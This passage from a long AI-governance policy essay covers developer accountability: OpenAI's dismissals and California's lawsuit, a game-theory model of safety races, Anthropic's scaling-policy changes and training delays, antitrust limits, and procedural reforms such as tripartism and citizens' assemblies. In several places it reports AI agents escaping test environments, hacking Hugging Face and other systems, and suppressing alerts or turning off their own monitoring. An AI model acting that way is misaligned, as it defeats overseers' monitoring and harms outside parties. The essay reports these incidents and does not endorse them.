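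The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

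Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company may fire someone for sharing secrets, even with a well-meaning evaluator. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared, whether a manager had approved it, and whether OpenAI had punished other staff as harshly for similar breaches. SB 53 lets covered employees sue if a company punishes them for disclosing catastrophic risks, so a court could examine these facts if the law covered the researchers and they sued.

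For now this is a reason for concern about OpenAI's protection of people who report problems, but not proof that it retaliated. Even if it didn't, someone who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may say less to the next assessor, unless OpenAI makes very clear what staff are allowed to share. Balesni, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls asking colleagues in that last week why they were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

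### What have governments alleged?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the Hugging Face attack in July was a foreseeable result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

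The suit relies on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 had been little help because the state concluded that the attack fell below the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The suit supports Lina Khan's point that older laws already apply to AI companies. The case also shows that a law about catastrophes can fail to cover an incident that seriously warns of one.

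OpenAI's record on volunteering bad news is mixed. It announced the attack on July 21, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. In October it disclosed that agents running inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned off monitoring, and Bonta now cites that disclosure against it. A company deserves some credit for publishing its failures, because doing so gives its opponents evidence.

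Bonta accuses OpenAI of being much less open with his office. He served a subpoena in late September, and according to the complaint, OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* takes this passage from CyberScoop's report and notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that he is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. If Bonta is right, OpenAI has evaded an enforcer's demands for information, despite being candid when it could choose what to reveal. A judge can settle this fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with the answers.

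Other inquiries are at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research.

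By August 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed all of the EU's code of practice, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. The code is voluntary, so Meta's refusal doesn't show that it breaks the AI Act. We also can't conclude that OpenAI keeps to the code because it signed.

### Comparing five developers

The table assesses five developers against the six duties, using the evidence above and their conduct in lobbying and in court. "Unknown" means that public evidence is missing or too thin for a judgment.

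| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read unclear terms by their purpose | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Volunteer bad news | Mixed | Fairly good | Unknown | Poor | Unknown |
| Give safety staff money and authority | Unknown | Unknown | Some evidence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Protect people who report problems | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
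| Obey rulings while appealing | Disputed | Good in one case | Unknown | Unknown | Good in one case |
| Not secretly undermine rules it supports | Poor in 2022 | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Meta's rating is "poor" because it concealed evidence of harm to children, though that evidence concerned social media rather than AI. Anthropic's rating is "fairly good" because it disclosed hacks by its own agents and because of the terms it gave METR.

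When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its models, the company complied within hours. xAI published a summary of its training data while suing to overturn the law that required one. The summary was short, and no court has decided whether it was adequate. OpenAI's record on obeying rulings depends on whether it really gave minimal answers to California's subpoenas.

OpenAI's low mark for undermining rules comes from the paper it privately sent EU officials in 2022. Anthropic's comes from its leaked bill, which would have overridden state rules on audits and incident reports even though the company had endorsed SB 53. Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted a national law to replace state ones, so only the details were secret. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code and xAI's lawsuits don't count against them here, because both companies opposed those rules openly.

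More than half of the table's entries are "unknown", and most of those are for Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI looks worst partly because outsiders have examined it most closely, so the table can't be used to rank the five companies by how earnestly they comply. California's officials may be able to fill some of the gaps using the confidential risk assessments that large developers send them under SB 53, normally every three months.

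## Can a company comply in earnest when its rivals do not?

A developer that obeys the spirit of a safety rule has to compete with others that may not. Anthropic gave this as a reason in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. In November it delayed a training run without waiting for other developers to do the same. A simple model from game theory helps explain both decisions.

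### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers, A and B, are subject to the same safety rule, and each decides whether to follow it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs in points of profit.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A defects | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B complies, A gets 10 points by defecting and 8 by complying. If B defects, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by complying. A therefore gains 2 points by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 5 points each, although they would have got 8 each by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

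A penalty can change the outcome. If a regulator catches defectors with probability *p* and fines them *F* points, defecting costs *p* × *F* on average, so complying is more profitable only if *p* × *F* is more than 2. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 8 points, which is everything a developer earns when both comply. If a point is worth $50 million, the fine must exceed $400 million, but California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Raising the chance of detection to 80% lowers the required fine to just over 2.5 points.

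These numbers apply only to breaches that a regulator can punish. A developer that complies creatively breaks no rule, so it is very unlikely to be fined, and no fine is large enough to deter it.

The model also covers only one round. Suppose the developers compete for years, and each complies until it sees the other defect, then defects for good. Defecting now gains 2 points once but loses 3 points in every later round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, complying is better when 2 < 3*d*/(1 − *d*), or when *d* is above 0.4. Two fairly patient developers could then comply without any regulator. But each would have to see what the other was doing, and later losses would not deter a developer that expects to end the race by winning it.

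Good conduct may also bring rewards that the table ignores. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If such rewards are worth more than 2 points, a company should comply even when its rivals don't. Finally, the table counts only the companies' profits, though strangers could lose far more than either developer if both defect.

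### What does competition excuse?

Joseph Heath, whose account of market failures helped define earnest compliance, treats business as an adversarial activity, somewhat like sport. It would be cruel to ruin a neighbor on purpose, but a company may cut its prices knowing that a rival will go bankrupt, because price competition benefits customers. Competition doesn't excuse profiting from a market failure, however. Dumping waste in a river also lets a company cut its prices, but it harms people downstream.

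Skipping a safety test resembles dumping waste, since strangers bear much of the risk. On Heath's view, a company can't justify skipping it by saying that its rivals do the same. The case is harder if complying alone would put a careful developer out of business and leave its customers to a careless one, because strangers would then be no safer. A company in that position has a partial excuse, but it has to show that complying really would put it out of business, and it should still take every precaution it can afford.

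A company may also have a duty to lobby for a rule that binds everyone. Supporting such a rule puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than following it alone, because its rivals would have to follow it too. With the payoffs above, an enforced rule would raise each developer from 5 points to 8. A company that says it would comply if others did therefore has little reason to oppose an adequate rule. If it cites its rivals' conduct while paying to defeat the rule, it is like Cohen's kidnapper, because it is helping to make true the claim it relies on.

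But a general duty to lobby would increase the corporate influence that many democratic critics already consider excessive. A narrower duty avoids most of that problem. The company should tell legislators openly what it can't do alone, give them the evidence, and not work against an adequate rule just because it prefers a different one. It can do this as a petitioner and a source of evidence, without drafting anything.

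### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the older versions, the company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then but kept the new approach.

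The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ a lot. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry should have security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to share its policy ideas with officials. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is the patient developer's strategy in the repeated game, and it has the same weakness, which is that Anthropic needs to know what its rivals are doing.

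The policy argues that if one developer paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's spirit.

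Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its promise openly instead of keeping the words and emptying them of meaning. However, Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments. Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to change over time, but a company that can withdraw a promise just before it becomes hard to keep hasn't really limited itself.

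A law might not have held Anthropic to the promise either. Like OpenAI, the company has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may be unable to enforce the policy.

### Six weeks, fourteen days

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

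Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
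3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any later agreement. In the game's terms, they raise the chance of detection.

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. He said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. He wants Congress to impose a similar wait, of 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer.

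*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of how much difference this would make from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would take about two weeks longer to automate AI research fully and four weeks longer to automate nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days under federal law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

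These medians come from wide ranges, and the last estimate generously assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The group also wants a much longer pause, so one might expect it to find small steps inadequate. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

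Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase a good part of a company's lead without making the public much safer.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. The delay was therefore not new information, but the disclosure is some evidence that it is real, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from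 February to June, which is better evidence of a substantial sacrifice. Amodei says this probably used up much of a lead of several months.

In the second essay, Amodei also calls for a stronger law than the bill Anthropic had taken to Congress. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of liability. He would let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases and internal training that pose an "unacceptable risk". These positions answer several objections to the leaked bill. Legislators should still ask for the new legislative wording, because the leaked bill was weaker than the essay that came before it.

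### Can safeguards survive the need for money?

On a more pessimistic view, a developer's good intentions hardly matter. Frontier models cost so much to train that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return and can back a less cautious rival instead. Developers that sacrifice much profit for safety fall behind, so those that remain at the frontier behave like other profit-seeking companies. Nobody outside a company can enforce its internal policies, and management can abandon them when they become inconvenient.

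Pessimists often cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The pessimists conclude that legislators should treat a developer's safety proposals as ordinary lobbying.

The end of Anthropic's promise to pause fits this argument well. The months it spent holding back Mythos fit less well, although safer products can also be more profitable. How much a company can sacrifice depends on how far ahead it is and how much money it has. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race in September and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. In November it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. A company in that position has a weaker excuse for cutting corners than a struggling rival.

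Public shareholders may add to the pressure. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it's hard to tell whether investors minded the delay. Nobody knows how shareholders would react to a delay of a year.

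### Would coordinated slowing be a cartel?

Amodei's second step requires competitors to agree to slow down, which American antitrust law may forbid. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a bare agreement among competitors to limit output is illegal whatever its motive. If the limit is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. Developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own schedule, but that wouldn't solve the prisoner's dilemma.

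In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected safety as an antitrust defense. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

Amodei's September essay therefore mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request as a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative predicts that the proposal would lead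 to a cartel and doubts that the evaluators would be independent. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator, and that the evaluator METR is partly funded by a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

The game shows why these suspicions are reasonable. Both developers get 8 points instead of 5 if they cooperate. The extra points might come from avoiding a disaster, or from spending less on research and charging customers more, and the table would look the same either way. Telling a safety agreement from a cartel requires looking at the effects on everyone else. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only specified dangerous research, excluded any discussion of prices or customers, expired on a fixed date, and let a public agency reject the agreement and publish its terms. Without an agency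 in charge, a few developers would set terms for their competitors, as the coal producers did in *Carter Coal*.

A law would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress imposes a waiting period, no developer has to make a deal with a rival. Developers can campaign for the law together, because the *Noerr* doctrine protects joint lobbying from antitrust claims. They would need an antitrust exemption mainly for private agreements made before Congress acts.

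Karpf also says in the title that Amodei is not the person to set the pace. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei now says that only a legal mandate can ensure "universal compliance". On the same day, Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Eleven weeks after the first essay, the only result in Washington was the voluntary White House accord.

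If the government decides which models are too dangerous, Lifland expects its judgments to be disputed, because the science of measuring risk is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

American law also can't bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow them too, and the article concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own and keep its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. By these estimates, competition with China is a poor reason to reject a 60- to 90-day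 wait, but a serious objection to a multi-year pause by the United States alone.

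## Can better procedures supply the legitimacy that companies lack?

A rule can be legitimate even if companies proposed it. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, for example, the Supreme Court accepted the coal producers' proposed prices because a public commission made the final decision. Reformers have suggested several other ways to control what companies contribute to a rule.

| Design | Role it leaves to companies | Defect it repairs | How it could fail |
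|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding companies | Source of evidence, when officials ask | Companies' interests conflict with the law's purpose | Officials lose knowledge, or meet companies anyway |
| Giving watchdogs the regulator's powers | Any role, with a critic present | A regulator can go easy on a company unnoticed | The watchdog may be captured or speak for few people |
| Letting outsiders contest decisions | Any role except final judge | People can't challenge decisions that affect them | Appeals take time, and companies can afford more of them |
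| Asking randomly chosen citizens | Witness, and sometimes proposer | Companies or officials alone decide how much risk the public bears | The sponsor picks the question and ignores the answer |
| Limiting money and access | Petitioner and source of evidence | Companies have more influence than citizens | Money and advice find another route |

### Treating AI companies like tobacco companies

The strictest design comes from public health. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The convention had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

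The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. They should refuse any law the industry drafted or helped to draft, and any voluntary code it offers in place of binding rules. Nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that sets tobacco policy. Governments should also ban the industry's political donations or require full disclosure of them.

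A government that applied these rules to AI would have turned away OpenAI's June plan and Anthropic's draft bill, and would not have agreed to the White House accord. But even under these rules, the strictest design, it could still require companies to supply test results as evidence and penalize them for giving false ones.

Many governments follow the guidelines poorly. The watchdog STOP assessed 100 countries in its *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*. Scores worsened in 46 and improved in 34, and only 14 countries had a register of tobacco lobbyists. The index measures how governments treat the industry, so it can't show whether Article 5.3 reduces smoking.

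Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022) interviewed 115 officials, campaigners and researchers in Ethiopia, India and Uganda for *Norms, rules and policy tools*, and found one reason for the poor results. Health officials generally supported the rules, but officials in other departments often barely knew them. A trade official in Uganda admitted the conflict of interest and added, "you have to support the economy." The United States has a similar problem in AI policy, because its testing body, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

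Do AI companies resemble tobacco companies closely enough to justify excluding them from shaping their own regulation? Birhane and colleagues see the same tactics in both industries. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that tobacco and asbestos companies hid research on the harms of their products for decades, and predicts that technology companies will do much the same.

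But the conflict of interest is much greater for tobacco companies than for AI developers. An Ethiopian official told Ralston and colleagues that public health policy aims to reduce the number of tobacco users to zero. Few people want to eliminate AI use, and a developer can make money from a model that helps doctors and harms nobody. STOP itself calls tobacco "unique and unlike any other industry", although it says this to argue for harsher treatment of tobacco companies.

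Regulators would also lose more knowledge by excluding AI companies than by excluding tobacco companies. Scientists can study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but they can't study an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. This is a good reason to keep hearing from developers, though not to let them draft the rules.

Governments would also have to decide who counts as the industry. The Norwegian government's *Who is the tobacco industry?* includes lobbyists in its definition, and warns officials about think tanks, lawyers and researchers who further the industry's interests. A similar rule for AI could exclude a large share of the experts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote one call for "evidence-based" AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose, including one who was a vice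 president at Meta. Yet a ban on everyone with such ties might also exclude METR, whose staff work inside Anthropic to check it.

In a statement quoted by WHO (2025), Philip Morris says it supports Article 5.3 but that officials misread it and shut out people who have nothing to do with tobacco. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but a similar rule for AI would carry a real risk of shutting out people unconnected to the industry. It would be better for officials to borrow particular rules, such as meeting developers in public, keeping developers' employees off decision-making bodies, and refusing to accept voluntary pledges in place of law.

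### Giving watchdogs the regulator's powers

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose letting companies keep negotiating with regulators, but with a public-interest group taking part. They worry that the trust that makes the enforcement pyramid work can also lead to capture, because a regulator that deals with the same company for years may start to overlook its breaches. Under their proposal, which they call *tripartism*, the group would also get all the information the regulator has and the same power to prosecute.

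In California, a safety group or a union could then read the confidential risk assessments that developers send to the state. It could also sue a developer that broke its own safety framework, which only the attorney general can do now.

Suppose a regulator overlooks four out of every ten breaches. A watchdog with the same information notices half of those and prosecutes them, so only two in ten go unpunished. But if the watchdog gets its money from the regulated companies and overlooks the same four, it adds nothing. A watchdog therefore has to be independent of both the companies and the regulator.

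A watchdog can also be too aggressive. If it prosecutes a company that reported its own mistake, other companies will learn to hide theirs. Ayres and Braithwaite want groups to compete for the seat, so that a better watchdog can replace one that is captured or unreasonable.

Somebody still has to choose the groups. Hussain and Moriarty's doubts about groups that depend on a few rich donors apply, for example, to Public First Action, which has taken money from Anthropic. A legislature could bar groups that take developers' money, limit each group's term, and give seats to groups with different members, such as a union and a consumer organization.

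Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some test results could help people make weapons. A few members of each group could get security clearances. But they couldn't tell the other members what they had read, so the others would have to trust them, much as the public now has to trust the regulator.

### Letting outsiders contest decisions

Tripartism gives power to groups that somebody has selected. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, want many more people to be able to challenge decisions about AI. They name three conditions for this:

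1. People can organize and act as a group, because few individuals have the time or money to bring a complaint.
2. Several bodies share power and check one another.
3. People can get information that doesn't come from the company alone.

The Australian government's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare, shows why they want several channels. Its victims complained to the department and campaigned on social media. A whistleblower helped start the press coverage, lawyers brought a class action, and an ombudsman and several Senate committees investigated. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023, about seven years after the scheme began. That delay would be much too long for a dangerous AI model.

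Cohen and Suzor also suggest changes to the committees that write technical standards, which industry has long dominated. Members could compete to be chair and could publish dissenting opinions. If a union's expert objected to a European AI standard, for example, the Commission could read the objection before deciding whether to recognize the standard.

Power can also be divided inside a company. Cohen and Suzor borrow an example from Braithwaite, in which a drug company's production manager can overrule an unfavorable finding by quality control only if the chief executive signs off. A law could require the same when an AI developer overrules its safety team. The chief executive could then no longer claim ignorance, and a regulator could ask for the signed decision. Cohen and Suzor add that internal critics like these need protection from arbitrary dismissal.

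Courts can do only part of this. They usually need a clear legal limit to enforce, and some require a person to show a concrete injury before suing. Nobody can show an injury from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a legislature would have to create a right to challenge safety rules before any harm occurs. Companies would use that right too, and they can afford more lawyers than most other challengers. To discourage appeals meant only to cause delay, a rule could stay in force during an appeal unless the company shows that the rule is probably unlawful.

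### Do company-run consultations count?

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Assemblies are well suited to the question of how much risk the public should bear, which companies' expertise can't answer. Some have considered AI. In early 2024, for example, an assembly of 60 people met over three weekends and advised the Belgian government on Europe's AI policy, but the government did not have to follow their advice.

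AI companies have run their own consultations. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles used in training. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic merged similar statements, turned the popular ones into principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the ideas in these principles matched Anthropic's own constitution. The company kept its own constitution for the Claude it sold, and in 2024 added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights.

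OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The grants paid for useful research, but OpenAI didn't promise to adopt anything.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) objects that a company can't create a constitution by itself, because a country's constitution gets its authority from a people who govern themselves. Claude's came from a company that wanted the public's trust. Abiri thinks Anthropic borrowed the word "constitution" to make its power look familiar and acceptable, much as Meta's Oversight Board imitated a court. But he credits Anthropic with publishing its principles, which lets people debate them. Anthropic has also admitted that developers play an outsized role in choosing a model's values.

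Cohen and Suzor add the practical objection that the company running such an exercise decides what to ask, whom to invite and which answers are feasible, so it can leave out any question that threatens its business. For example, Anthropic asked people how Claude should behave, but not whether it should release Claude.

Even a binding vote can give users little power if the company sets the terms. Facebook used to let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result bound the company only if 30% of users took part. In 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes. About 88% of those who voted objected, but fewer than 1% of users had voted, so Facebook went ahead. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout for the failure of these votes.

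Company-run exercises are therefore evidence of what people want, and a company that listens is better than one that doesn't. But they don't provide authorization, because the participants can't force the company to do anything. They also concern how a product behaves, so they give a company no claim to write the law.

Abiri wants the public to write a constitution that every frontier model in a country must follow. The process would have four stages:

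1. The government educates the public about AI.
2. Anyone can propose ideas, in hearings, assemblies or online.
3. A small group of experts, officials and representatives writes the text in private.
4. The public debates and refines the draft, and then voters or an elected body ratify it.

A special court would then hear complaints against AI systems, and developers would use its decisions to train new models.

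This would give the constitution much better input legitimacy than Anthropic's exercise did. But companies could still heavily influence the private drafting in the third stage, and people debating the draft afterwards might not notice a clause that favored the companies. American courts might also object if xAI repeated the free speech argument it made against Colorado's law.

Frazier proposes a voluntary version. A council of 100 randomly chosen citizens would train for three months, serve for two years, and select three constitutions. AI developers, research organizations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit drafts. Developers would have to adopt one of the three only to win federal contracts that require it. This avoids some of the legal problems and leaves the choice to citizens. But CAISI would screen the drafts, and the council's independence would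 depend on the government and industry experts who prepared its training materials.

### Limiting money and access

Public hearings and assemblies accomplish little if legislators still fear a super PAC. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must act independently of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending.

Congress could start with disclosure. The Brennan Center, which also favors tighter rules, notes that the Supreme Court upheld disclosure by 8–1 in *Citizens United*. *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, describes a bill that would make groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections name everyone who gave them more than $10,000. Groups couldn't hide a donor by passing money through another organization, and their ads would have to name their top funders. The bill would also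 extend some disclosure rules to ads that promote a candidate without asking for votes, like the one that praised Josh Gottheimer.

The bill leaves a gap because a group may pay for election ads from a separate fund and name only the donors to that fund. Anthropic's restricted gifts to Public First Action could therefore have stayed secret, even if they indirectly increased the group's campaign spending.

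Donor disclosure also doesn't show who gets the money. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes the group's complaint that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network unlawfully hid the final recipients of their spending.

Limits on spending would do more, but they face bigger legal obstacles. The Center for American Progress' *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs* proposes that states stop giving corporations the legal power to spend on politics, which might have stopped Meta's donations but not Greg Brockman's personal gifts. It also proposes that Congress and campaigners challenge *SpeechNow*, the appeals court decision that allowed unlimited donations to super PACs. Overturning that decision would allow limits on Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future, though he could still buy ads himself.

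Lobbying needs different reforms. Federal lobbyists have to report which bills they worked on and how much money they received, but not whether they supported the bills. Colorado already requires lobbyists to state their position. Congress could go further and make companies publish any wording they propose. Anthropic's draft bill would then have become public when the company took it to Congress, instead of through a leak.

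Waiting periods stop officials from becoming lobbyists as soon as they leave office. Former US senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members one year, but both may immediately advise a company behind the scenes. Longer and broader bans would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they might also discourage engineers from joining CAISI, which needs people who understand frontier models. It would make sense to impose the longest waits on officials who write or enforce rules, and shorter ones on technical staff who only run tests.

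Public technical staff would address the problem Hall and Deardorff describe, that legislators make more progress on issues where lobbyists do some of the work. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies. Reviving it for AI would be fairly cheap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026, or $30 million a year at that rate. That annual sum would pay for 120 public experts at $250,000 each. But Congress closed the old office by defunding it, and could do the same to a new one that displeased powerful donors.

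### How a company's draft could become a public standard

Several of these designs work better together. Suppose five developers propose a standard for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The standard would require extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge. The table shows how a government could turn this proposal into a rule.

| Step | What happens | Legitimacy it adds |
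|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Congress sets the standard's purpose and names an agency director to decide | Input, because voters can remove those who gave the director this power |
| Proposal | The developers publish their draft, their evidence and a list of their meetings with officials | Throughput, because the process is open |
| Checking | Public experts run their own tests, and a union and a safety group see all the data | Throughput from balanced access, and output if they find mistakes |
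| Public judgment | A citizens' assembly advises on how much risk is acceptable | Some input, though nobody elected its members |
| Decision | The director adopts, changes or rejects the draft and publishes the reasons | Throughput, because a known person must answer for the result |
| Appeal | Companies and public groups can ask an independent panel to correct errors | Throughput, because people can contest the decision |
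| Review | After a year, the agency publishes how well the standard has worked, and Congress can change it | Output from better results, and input from renewed control by Congress |

The public experts give a practical task to three groups of 100 novices. Ten succeed without a model, 12 with a model that scores 40%, and 25 with one that scores 50%. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be chance, but the rise to 25 shows that the developers' threshold of 60% would have let a dangerous model through. The assembly advises that any clear increase in danger is too much, so the director lowers the threshold to 45% and explains why.

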